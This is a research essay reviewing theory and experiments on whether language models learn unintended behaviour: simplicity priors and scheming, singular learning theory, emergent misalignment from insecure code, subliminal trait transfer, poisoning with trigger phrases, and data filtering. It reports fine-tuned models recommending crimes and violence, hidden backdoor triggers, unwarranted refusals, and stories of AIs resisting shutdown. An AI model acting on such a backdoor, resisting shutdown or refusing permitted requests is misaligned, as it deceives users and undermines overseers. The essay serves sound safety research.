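Belrose and Pope give more specific reasons to think that networks' biases work against scheming. First, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, but a schemer has to change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle cue. However, language models already have to do this. In a medical report, changing "negative" to "positive" should change most of what follows, and a good model learns that. Second, deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have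 trouble with the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to require. That limit applies to a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning can use many passes, although its developers can then read some of the reasoning.

The running time of a program also matters, although Christiano's argument about the universal prior ignores it. A speed prior penalises slow programs as well as long ones. One version adds log₂ of the number of steps to a program's length. If a program took 10⁶⁰ steps to simulate a universe, this would add about 199 bits, far more than the 51 bits that Cohen estimated the simpler explanation saved. Davis said he had assumed networks were closer to a speed prior. Byrnes agreed that deception takes more computation than honesty, because the system has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but he thought this might be only very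 slight evidence against deception.

### What an exception costs

If P is the distribution of human writing, a program for Q has to contain everything in P's program plus a condition and an alternative. Suppose the condition is a particular sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Specifying it takes 3 × log₂ 50,000, or about 47 bits. When the condition is met, Q imitates one of 1,000 other kinds of author that the model already represents, and specifying which one takes about 10 bits. Connecting the condition to the alternative takes, say, another 5 bits. Q's program is then about 62 bits longer than P's, so Q's prior weight is smaller by a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁸.

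That makes any particular Q extremely unlikely, but there are 2⁴⁷ possible conditions and 2¹⁰ alternatives, which give about 2⁵⁷ exceptions of this form. Their combined weight is 2⁵⁷ × 2⁻⁶², or 1/32 of P's weight. Once again, the number of possibilities cancels the penalty for specifying one of them, so the total depends mainly on the 5 bits for the connection, the figure we know least about.

Most of these exceptions would do no harm. If one of the 1,000 authors is malign, the harmful exceptions have only about 1/32,000 of P's weight. Most random sequences of three tokens are also gibberish that nobody will type. Exceptions that depend on a meaningful condition, such as a date after training ended, are more worrying because the condition may hold in millions of conversations. If the network already represents a million such conditions, specifying one takes only about 20 bits. However, the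 training text would rule out exceptions whose conditions often held in that text.

These figures are illustrative, and a network doesn't store its behaviour as a program with a separate line for each exception. But the calculation shows that a learner that prefers simplicity can be very unlikely to learn a particular exception and still have a noticeable chance of learning at least one. To find out how large that chance is, researchers would have to measure how easily networks acquire conditional behaviour that their training data neither reward nor penalise.

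### Is "what a human would write" simple?

Every distribution that fits the training text has to reproduce human writing on ordinary text, so they all need the same large number of bits for that part. The comparison therefore depends on how many extra bits each needs to specify what happens in unfamiliar contexts. A network that already computes what a person would write can apply the same computation to a new prompt without extra bits. This gives it an advantage over a network that imitates people on ordinary text but has a special rule for unfamiliar contexts.

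This is probably the best argument that simplicity favours the intended distribution for a base model. Whether simplicity favours it is less clear when the network already has several computations that agree on the training text. Given an unfamiliar prompt, the model could continue as the apparent writer would, as a typical web page would, or as an AI system whose output was in the training text would. These may all take about the same number of bits, so the preference for simplicity gives little indication of which the network will use.

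For an assistant, the data may even favour the unintended rule. Suppose raters approve the true answer 95% of the time and a plausible false one the other 5%. A network that models both the facts and the raters can follow "give the true answer" or "give the answer a rater would approve", and neither rule is much longer than the other. If the network can predict exactly when raters make mistakes, the second rule has almost no loss. The first does best by giving the true answer a probability of 0.95, with an average loss of about 0.2 nats per example. After 1,000 examples, the odds have shifted by a factor of about 10⁸⁶ in favour of the second, unintended rule. The first would have to be more than 286 bits simpler to make up for this.

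Clean data would remove this problem, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that even a perfect specification may not be enough. Human values involve many special cases and fine distinctions, so a heuristic that complies with them on most training inputs could be much simpler than a model of the values. Training might then settle on the heuristic, even if only the model of the values achieves the lowest possible loss.

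### Singular learning theory

To explain how a learner could prefer a simpler solution that fits less well, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. It concerns a Bayesian learner that spreads its probability over all possible settings of a network's weights. Let U be a region of settings around a solution u. The learner's posterior probability for the region is proportional to Zₙ(U), which adds up the prior times exp(−n × loss) for every setting in the region, where n is the number of samples. Under certain technical conditions, and for large n,

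−log Zₙ(U) ≈ n × ℓₙ(u) + λ(u) × log n

Here ℓₙ(u) is the solution's average loss on the training samples, and λ(u) is its local learning coefficient, which measures complexity. The error in the approximation grows very slowly, as log log n.

The coefficient λ describes how quickly the range of good settings shrinks as the number of samples grows. For example, a network might have a single weight w whose best value is 0. With n samples, the posterior is concentrated on settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the lowest. If the excess loss is w², this range is 0.02 wide at 10,000 samples and 0.002 wide at a million. If the excess loss is w⁴, the range is 0.2 wide at 10,000 samples and about 0.063 wide at a million, so it goes from 10 times as wide as the range for w² to about 32 times as wide. λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

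This also explains how more data can change the odds between two solutions with the same loss, even though it can't change the odds between two individual parameter settings with equal loss. Each solution is surrounded by slightly worse settings, and more data rules these out faster around the more complex solution.

Now let U contain a simple, unintended solution and V a more complex, intended one. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

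log odds of U over V ≈ (λ_V − λ_U) × log n − n × (ℓ_U − ℓ_V)

Suppose the simple solution's loss is 0.001 nats higher and its λ is 50 lower. The table gives both terms, using natural logarithms.

| Samples | Advantage from simplicity | Penalty for higher loss | Log odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 10 | +451 |
| 50,000 | 541 | 50 | +491 |
| 500,000 | 656 | 500 | +156 |
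| 670,000 | 671 | 670 | about 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 691 | 1,000 | −309 |

The learner prefers the unintended solution until it has about 670,000 samples. This preference is strongest at 50,000 samples, so over part of the range, adding data makes the problem worse. After the crossover, the intended solution quickly becomes overwhelmingly more probable. If the two losses are equal, the penalty column is zero, and the learner prefers the simple, unintended solution at any n, by a margin that keeps growing.

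Language models train on far more data than this. If each of ten trillion tokens counts as a sample, a solution with 0.001 nats more loss would need a λ lower by more than 300 million to remain preferred. Simplifications that affect ordinary text are therefore unlikely to be preferred unless they reduce λ enormously. A simplification that matters only in very rare contexts needs a much smaller reduction. With ten billion documents and a loss gap as small as Q's, about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ nats per document, the total penalty is only 0.14 nats, which a λ lower by 0.01 would outweigh. So the theory gives us most reason to worry about shortcuts that drop some rare part of human judgement.

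That doesn't favour Q, because Q adds an exception rather than leaving something out. The theory may not count strongly against Q either. According to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, λ depends on the distribution that generates the data. If some weights affect the output only in contexts that the source never produces, they can take any value without changing the loss, so they add nothing to λ. Solutions that differ only in those weights have the same value for both terms of the formula, so the choice between them depends on the prior, however much data the learner receives.

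Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that compressing a model could push it back towards a shortcut that training had moved it away from. Developers compress models to run on phones or robots by removing weights or storing them less precisely, which usually gives up some accuracy to reduce complexity. Compression could therefore favour the shortcut if the intended behaviour is the more complex solution. This is a prediction from the theory, which developers could check by repeating their safety tests on the compressed model.

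### From Bayesian learners to gradient descent

The formula doesn't directly describe how anyone trains a language model. A Bayesian learner considers every setting of the weights at once, while gradient descent follows a single path from one starting setting and may never reach the region with the highest posterior probability. Where it ends up also depends on the step size, the order of the examples and the random starting weights, which made a difference in D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests.

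Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that the solutions gradient descent favours may change during training in roughly the same way as those a Bayesian learner favours change as it receives more samples. Early in training, a model would then favour simple solutions with a somewhat higher loss, and later it would move to more complex and accurate ones.

They cite as support an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers on in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains examples of a linear relationship, and the network has to predict the next value. A network can learn a general method for estimating such relationships, or it can memorise the particular ones in its training data. Gradient descent first approached the general solution, which had a lower estimated λ, and then moved to the memorising solution, which had a higher one. The theory predicts this order,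 but the experiment covers only one small task. The simpler solution also generalised better in this task, whereas the argument about human values depends on the simpler solution being the dangerous one, so a low λ doesn't tell us which kind of solution we have.

### Equal loss and later performance

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, the 2022 study of models trained on artificial text, gave early evidence that training reaches some language models more readily than others with the same loss. The researchers could change performance on later tasks without changing the loss by using larger models, continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, or switching to a different training algorithm. Among models with equal loss, the flatter ones, whose loss rose less when the researchers changed the weights slightly, tended to do better. The researchers also proved that the noise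 from training on small batches of text pushes gradient descent towards flatter solutions.

Later work has extended both parts of this result. Reizinger and colleagues used off-support prompts to show that small remaining differences in loss don't explain the effect. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' λ serves a similar purpose to flatness, but also covers solutions where the loss doesn't rise at all in some directions. Such solutions are common in neural networks.

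Longer training improved generalisation in the 2022 study but led to memorisation in Carroll and colleagues' experiment. The formula suggests an explanation. In the 2022 study, the loss had stopped falling, so only the preference for flatter solutions still moved the weights. In the regression task, memorising still reduced the loss, and this reduction eventually outweighed the extra complexity. Both studies measured how well small models performed on harmless tasks, so neither result shows whether the flatter of two equally accurate language models is also more likely to keep imitating people when a prompt is unlike anything in its training text.

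## What have experiments shown about models learning an unintended distribution?

When several solutions fit the training data, researchers can find out which one a network has learned by testing it on inputs where the solutions give different answers. In an early example, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on the same data and compared what the copies had learned.

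### One hundred copies of BERT

All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. On held-out pairs from MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs.

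A crude rule works on many such pairs, namely that one sentence implies another if it contains all the other's words. A person would instead assume that the task is about what the sentences mean. The researchers therefore tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic set that includes pairs on which the rule fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would score 50%. The table gives the copies' scores on four kinds of sentence for which the rule gives the wrong answer.

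| Kind of sentence | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Phrase such as "The tourist by the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Most copies had learned something close to the crude rule, while a few were right more than half the time on some kinds of sentence. This difference did not show up in their held-out scores. McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end at many points that fit the training data equally well, so small accidents decide which one a model reaches. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the copies that followed the crude rule and the copies that generalised better lie in separate basins, so moving a model's weights in a straight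 line from one group to the other raises the loss along the way. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) also compares models that differ only in their random seed, on sentence pairs, paraphrase recognition and grammar judgements.

BERT is much smaller than current language models, and its mistakes on HANS were harmless. More recent experiments have found that larger models can learn a harmful interpretation of their training data.

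### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. A person who read these examples would probably conclude that the developers wanted a model that writes insecure code. GPT-4o did learn to write it, but Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that such a model also begins to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight questions they had selected and in 6% of answers to 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

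In the most informative control, the user asked for the same kind of insecure code as material for a security course. Models trained on this version mostly did not show the broad misbehaviour. The code was nearly identical, so the difference must come from what the request implied about why someone would write it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any subject led to broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong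 answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

The effect also appeared in models with different training. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. Some versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, became misaligned after reinforcement learning in which an automatic grader rewarded wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad data in datasets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure.

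### Replications on other models

Later researchers have found the effect less reliable outside GPT-4o. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then had an AI judge score its completions of 240 neutral sentence openings on a scale from 0 to 10. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and then firing.

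The table gives the difference between the average scores of the secure and insecure versions for the five models that showed any significant effect.

| Model | Parameters | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
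| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only the first two showed the effect in both runs. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the effect. This trend is worrying, but it comes from few models, and training on insecure code may be a weak way to induce the effect in smaller ones. Wang and colleagues mention separate work in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after narrow fine-tuning.

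Nadaf also tried to repeat the security-course control on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts. Versions trained on insecure code gave them 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and versions trained on the same code with an educational purpose gave them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. If the two groups differed at all, the order was the reverse of the original result. Both rates are low and the model is much smaller than the largest that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, so this doesn't overturn the finding in GPT-4o. But the interpretation of emergent misalignment depends heavily on that control, and the control's result may not hold for every model.

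Schreiber and Goldstein also examined when misalignment appears, by saving copies of each model throughout 40 training steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8, before they could detect any misalignment. The average across the runs that showed misalignment was also 93%. They concluded that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, and that developers can usually avoid it by stopping early.

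*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) is less encouraging about separating the two. It found that a simple formula often predicts the rate at which a trained persona appears outside the training subject from the rate inside it. Common ways of restraining fine-tuning mostly lowered both rates together. The BERT copies reached very different solutions by accident, but Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) couldn't easily find a better solution for one narrow dataset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they varied the learning schedule and found no strong cases where a model fitted the data equally well but behaved much better elsewhere.

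### Inferring the author

One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model treats its training data as evidence about the author. Competent code with undisclosed security flaws suggests an author who wants to harm the user, and the model then answers other questions as that author would.

Suppose a model initially gives a 1% probability to a malicious author. Such an author puts a security flaw in half of all answers, and other authors do so by mistake in 5%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by ten:

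odds after three insecure answers = (1 ÷ 99) × 10³ ≈ 10 to 1

If the user has asked for insecure code to teach a class, both kinds of author would supply it about equally often, so the odds stay at 1 to 99 however many examples there are. This matches the result of the original control experiment. The same inference could lead a predictor to continue a superhuman solution as a malign AI would.

By this calculation, the model would be practically certain after 6,000 insecure answers that the author was malicious, yet GPT-4o answered most questions normally. A malicious author might also behave normally most of the time, which would lower the rate of malicious answers. Or the model may have learned a mixture, with some answers coming from the new character and the rest from the old assistant.

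Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. One component became more active in all of their misaligned models. They called it the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. Some of the reasoning models also wrote in their chain of thought that they were playing a "bad boy" character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar components in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these components and found stories about villains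 and domination.

These results are good evidence that the model had learned a suitable character before fine-tuning, probably from text about such people, but weaker evidence that it inferred an author from the data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives only a score, so there is no other author to infer. Wang and colleagues' explanation doesn't require the model to infer an author. Strengthening a malicious character makes the wrong answers more probable, which reduces the loss or increases the reward. It also makes the character's other habits more probable.

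### Rival explanations

Another explanation is that the breadth is an accident of optimisation. Fine-tuning changes whichever weights help with insecure code, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. Nadaf calls this the accumulation account and tried to test it against the inference account.

Nadaf gave the Qwen model identical answers, preceded by a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The difference in the network's internal activity therefore reflected who the model had been told was speaking. This difference followed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the speaker pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. Spreading a fixed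 number of bad examples over four subjects also increased misalignment, as we would expect if examples from several subjects are better evidence about a person's character.

All of this favours the inference account, but other results from the same work don't. Blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have prevented misalignment simply by preventing learning. Nadaf measured how strongly the first training step on various texts pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Insecure code pushed it harder than the same code with an educational purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared. Ordinary friendly conversation pushed it harder than either, which is difficult to explain as an inference about malice.

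Schreiber and Goldstein prefer a third explanation, in which fine-tuning erodes the good behaviour that earlier training produced. They found that models with higher initial alignment scores lost more alignment, even after accounting for model size. They acknowledge that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues' results with a version of GPT-4o without safety training are also evidence against a simple form of this explanation, because that model became misaligned despite having less good behaviour to lose.

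The effects of fine-tuning depend partly on the model's state beforehand. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict how badly it would answer each question afterward. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) shows that an earlier round of fine-tuning without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) can make the effects of a later round spread more widely. Developers often fine-tune models in several rounds, so a dataset's effect on one model may not predict its effect on another.

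### Old bird names

In December 2025 Betley and colleagues published a case in which the training data contained nothing harmful. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for the name of a bird with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, though a person might conclude from the same data that the developers wanted historical bird names.

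The inferred-author account easily explains this result, because people who used those names in earnest mostly lived in the nineteenth century. An erosion of safety training doesn't explain it, since speaking like a Victorian isn't unsafe. However, the data fit "use old names for birds" as well as "write as someone from 1838", and most people would probably find the narrower rule more natural.

Betley and colleagues reported a much weaker effect in open models. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect depends on what else is in the data. They trained models on requests with old answers under one user's name and requests with modern answers under other names, then asked the models ten general questions. An AI judge decided which responses sounded like they came from the nineteenth century. Without the modern examples, an eight-billion-parameter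 Qwen model gave such responses to the first user 8.1% of the time. With them, the rate rose to 71.9% for that user but stayed low for others. A small Gemma model reached 77.3%.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. If every example has both a question about birds and the same user's name, the data don't determine which of the two goes with the old-fashioned answers. Modern answers to other users remove that ambiguity, so the model associates the whole persona with the name. More data usually helps rule out an unintended solution, but here it strengthened a conditional one. Testing the old bird names alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

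### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a model learning a trait that a person could miss even after reading every training example. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the method. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model trains only on those numbers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes replies, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found this effect, called subliminal learning, in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

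Their theoretical explanation is that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher moves towards the teacher when it imitates the teacher's outputs on any subject. A network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this can happen. Let its output on number problems be w₁ + w₂ and its fondness for cats be w₁, with both weights starting at 0. Teaching it to like cats raises w₁ to 1, so its output on numbers also rises to 1. A student that starts at 0 and trains only to produce that output could use any pair of weights that add up to 1. Gradient descent changes both equally and stops at 0.5 each:

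fondness for cats = w₁ = 0.5

The student has acquired half of the teacher's fondness for cats from data about numbers. If a different student's output on numbers were w₂ − w₁, the same training would change its w₁ to −0.5 and make it dislike cats. A student with any attitude to cats could fit the training data, and the attitude it ends up with depends on its internal arrangement.

This explanation predicts that traits won't pass between unrelated models, and several experiments support this. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training. When OLMo students were trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers, the rate went from 1.5% to 1.7%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. It proposes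 that a teacher's preference changes its numbers in an almost random way, and that only a very similar network can trace those changes back to the preference.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disputes part of this. It tested base models instead of chat models and found transfer between teachers and students with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures, although transfer in one direction didn't guarantee transfer in the other. It also found the effect without LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a network's weights, so LoRA can't always be the cause. A shared starting point may therefore make transfer easier without being necessary. This matters because developers also train models on web text from other companies' systems.

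*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the trait's transfer from teacher to student depends mostly on rare positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student removes most of the transfer. The paper also reports that the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. This is close to inferring an author, but from numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

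Students don't always learn exactly the trait their teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested preferences for 30 colours and found that a teacher's favourite also made students more likely to name similar colours. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can learn more complicated things from unrelated data, including hidden conditional behaviour and how to predict the outputs of a small random network. These students never matched their teachers, and the effect for the random network was large only when students trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead of just the tokens it produced.

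### Planted documents

The experiments described so far changed a model that had already learned to write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how little data could teach a model an exception to its normal behavior during pretraining. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data that taught a model to write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

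About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. Training on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest models didn't protect the largest ones. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the planted text made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Unlike the exception in distribution Q, this one appeared in the training data. The result shows how easily an exception can be learned once there is some evidence for it. Under a preference for short programs, the exception that depended on three particular tokens carried a penalty of about 62 bits, or 43 nats. If learning such an exception reduced the loss by one nat on each of 100 tokens in a document, a Bayesian learner would adopt it after that single document. Gradient descent needed more than 100 documents, so it required more evidence than this calculation suggests.

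Souly and colleagues also tested whether a hidden behaviour fades when a model trains on clean text. They taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a signal, then trained it for at least 1,700 more steps without the signal. The behaviour weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the earlier data. This gives some support to Cohen and Hutter's argument that training gradually removes a part of the network that does no useful work, but not to the idea that the removal is quick. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training, or whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents.

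### Ordinary data and base models

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the data because they expected or hoped for a strange result. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such data and found 6,575 datasets that look like ordinary post-training data but produce one of eight unexpected behaviours. Such datasets are therefore plentiful, but we can't infer how often developers would create one by accident, because the search selected for them. Leading AI models predicted the side effects better than people did.

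Tests on data that nobody designed to mislead show milder problems. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, and it became somewhat misaligned only as it also became slightly incoherent. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) searched released models for behaviours that post-training had taught but that appeared in the wrong context, such as refusing a request or contradicting the user without reason. For unwarranted refusals, 100% of the prompts that the search produced for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 caused a failure, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was built to find failures, these rates don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. But the failures did occur in commercial models whose developers were trying to get the intended behaviour.

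None of these experiments found a base model that had learned a catastrophic alternative from ordinary text alone, but their tests could easily have missed an exception as rare as Q's. The experiments do show that a base model's solution can change during training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models at different stages of pretraining a few film reviews and other texts with reversed labels, such as "negative" for a positive review. A model could follow the reversed pattern or the usual meaning of the words, and models often switched back and forth between the two as pretraining went on. On one set of film reviews, small models kept to the usual meaning, while large ones often followed the examples.

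## Can designers choose training data that make the intended distribution win?

Developers have little direct control over a network's inductive bias, but they choose its training text. Training on small datasets of insecure code or old bird names can change how a model behaves in unrelated conversations. Several research groups have tried to use this effect by choosing text that makes a model more likely to learn the distribution its designers want.

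### Four ways to change the data

Suppose a training set contains 100 stories in which engineers are about to shut down an AI, and the AI resists in 60 of them. A model that learns this frequency will have the AI resist in 60% of the similar stories it writes. If the model writes an assistant's lines the way it writes a fictional AI's, the assistant may also resist. Designers can change this in four ways.

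- They can remove text. Deleting 50 of the 60 stories about resistance leaves 10 out of 50, or 20%.
- They can add text. Another 540 stories in which the AI cooperates would bring the share down to 60 out of 640, or 9%.
- They can label text. If every story starts with a mark for good or bad behaviour, users can ask for a continuation of the good kind.
- They can widen the range of situations. Stories about shutdown don't cover an AI that someone offers control of a bank, so designers can write stories about that too.

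Removing text enlarges the set of distributions that fit, because there is less text to fit. Training no longer pushes the model towards the bad behaviour, but the remaining text doesn't rule it out. Adding text penalises distributions that give the new text low probability. Labelling keeps all the text but trains the model to predict differently after each label, and the designers then use only the predictions that follow the good label. Widening the range of text brings some off-support inputs into the training distribution.

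Removal also has to be thorough. A filter would have to find 56 of the 60 stories to reach 9% in the example by deletion alone. But designers who add hundreds of invented stories want a model of a corpus they have partly written, rather than a model of human writing as it is.

### Filtering and labels

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested filtering and labelling as ways to keep models with 124 million parameters from producing toxic language, personal information or badly formatted code. In the labelling method, called conditional training, a classifier scored each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model trained on all of this text with the ordinary loss. The researchers then prompted the model with the "good" marker to generate text.

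A model that learned the labelled text perfectly would then follow

P(text | good) = P(text) × P(good | text) ÷ P(good)

Suppose 1% of sentences are toxic, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the non-toxic ones. The toxic share of the sentences marked good is 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.9801), or about 0.1%. Deleting every flagged sentence would leave the same share, so labelling and filtering have the same target distribution. But a model trained with labels also learns from the flagged text.

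Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well but caused the largest loss of ability on two of the three tasks. Labelling the data from the start worked better than adding labels later. On personal information, a model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels covered only the second half of training and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. When another language model searched for prompts that would produce bad output, the scores kept rising over ten rounds and showed no clear sign of levelling off.

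The researchers pointed out in a forum post about the method, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, that a model trained with labels still predicts web text, which gives catastrophic outcomes very low probability. They therefore expected the model to avoid one class of catastrophe as long as prompts stay close to the training text. That condition excludes unfamiliar prompts, where distributions that fit the training text differ most because the text doesn't determine what "good" means.

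In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering, new text and labels to train models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). They had another model rewrite moderately harmful pages as lessons or conversations, such as one in which a parent explains a photograph of a lynching to a child. They turned the worst pages into requests that an assistant refuses, and then into articles about why such requests are wrong. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful text. During generation, a search procedure can discard the half of candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

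After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, and many of them began to comply. The table shows how often they complied as each kind of text was added.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
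| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags as well | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the models slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that was not trained on any harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. When they used the tags only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded. The models are small, and the test measures whether they comply with harmful requests, not whether they would do harm without being asked.

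Young describes a more recent use of labels, in which Geodesic Research trained Nemotron 120B on documents about AIs that can misbehave in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, but behave well otherwise. Later training that encourages bad behaviour may then affect only that mode. The bad behaviour would still be in the model, so developers would have to make sure that only the token can bring it out.

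### Self-fulfilling misalignment

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model could learn from this writing how AIs behave, then behave that way when told it is an AI, which is called self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI.

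They first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions about situations in which misbehaviour would be useful to an AI. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Each question has one aligned and one misaligned answer. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, other models wrote thousands of documents each, including news reports, lectures and stories. In some documents, an AI in a similar situation made the aligned choice, and in others it made the misaligned one. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

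One model trained on ordinary text, with 500 billion tokens of web pages followed by 50 billion tokens of better material in a stage called midtraining. For a second model, a filter removed text about AI, which was about 9% of the web pages. Two more models trained on the ordinary text plus added documents, about misaligned AI for one and aligned AI for the other, which made up about 1% of the training text. In other versions, the added documents appeared only in a final billion tokens, where they made up half the text. All the models then had the same post-training on about two million conversations and a set of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

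| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
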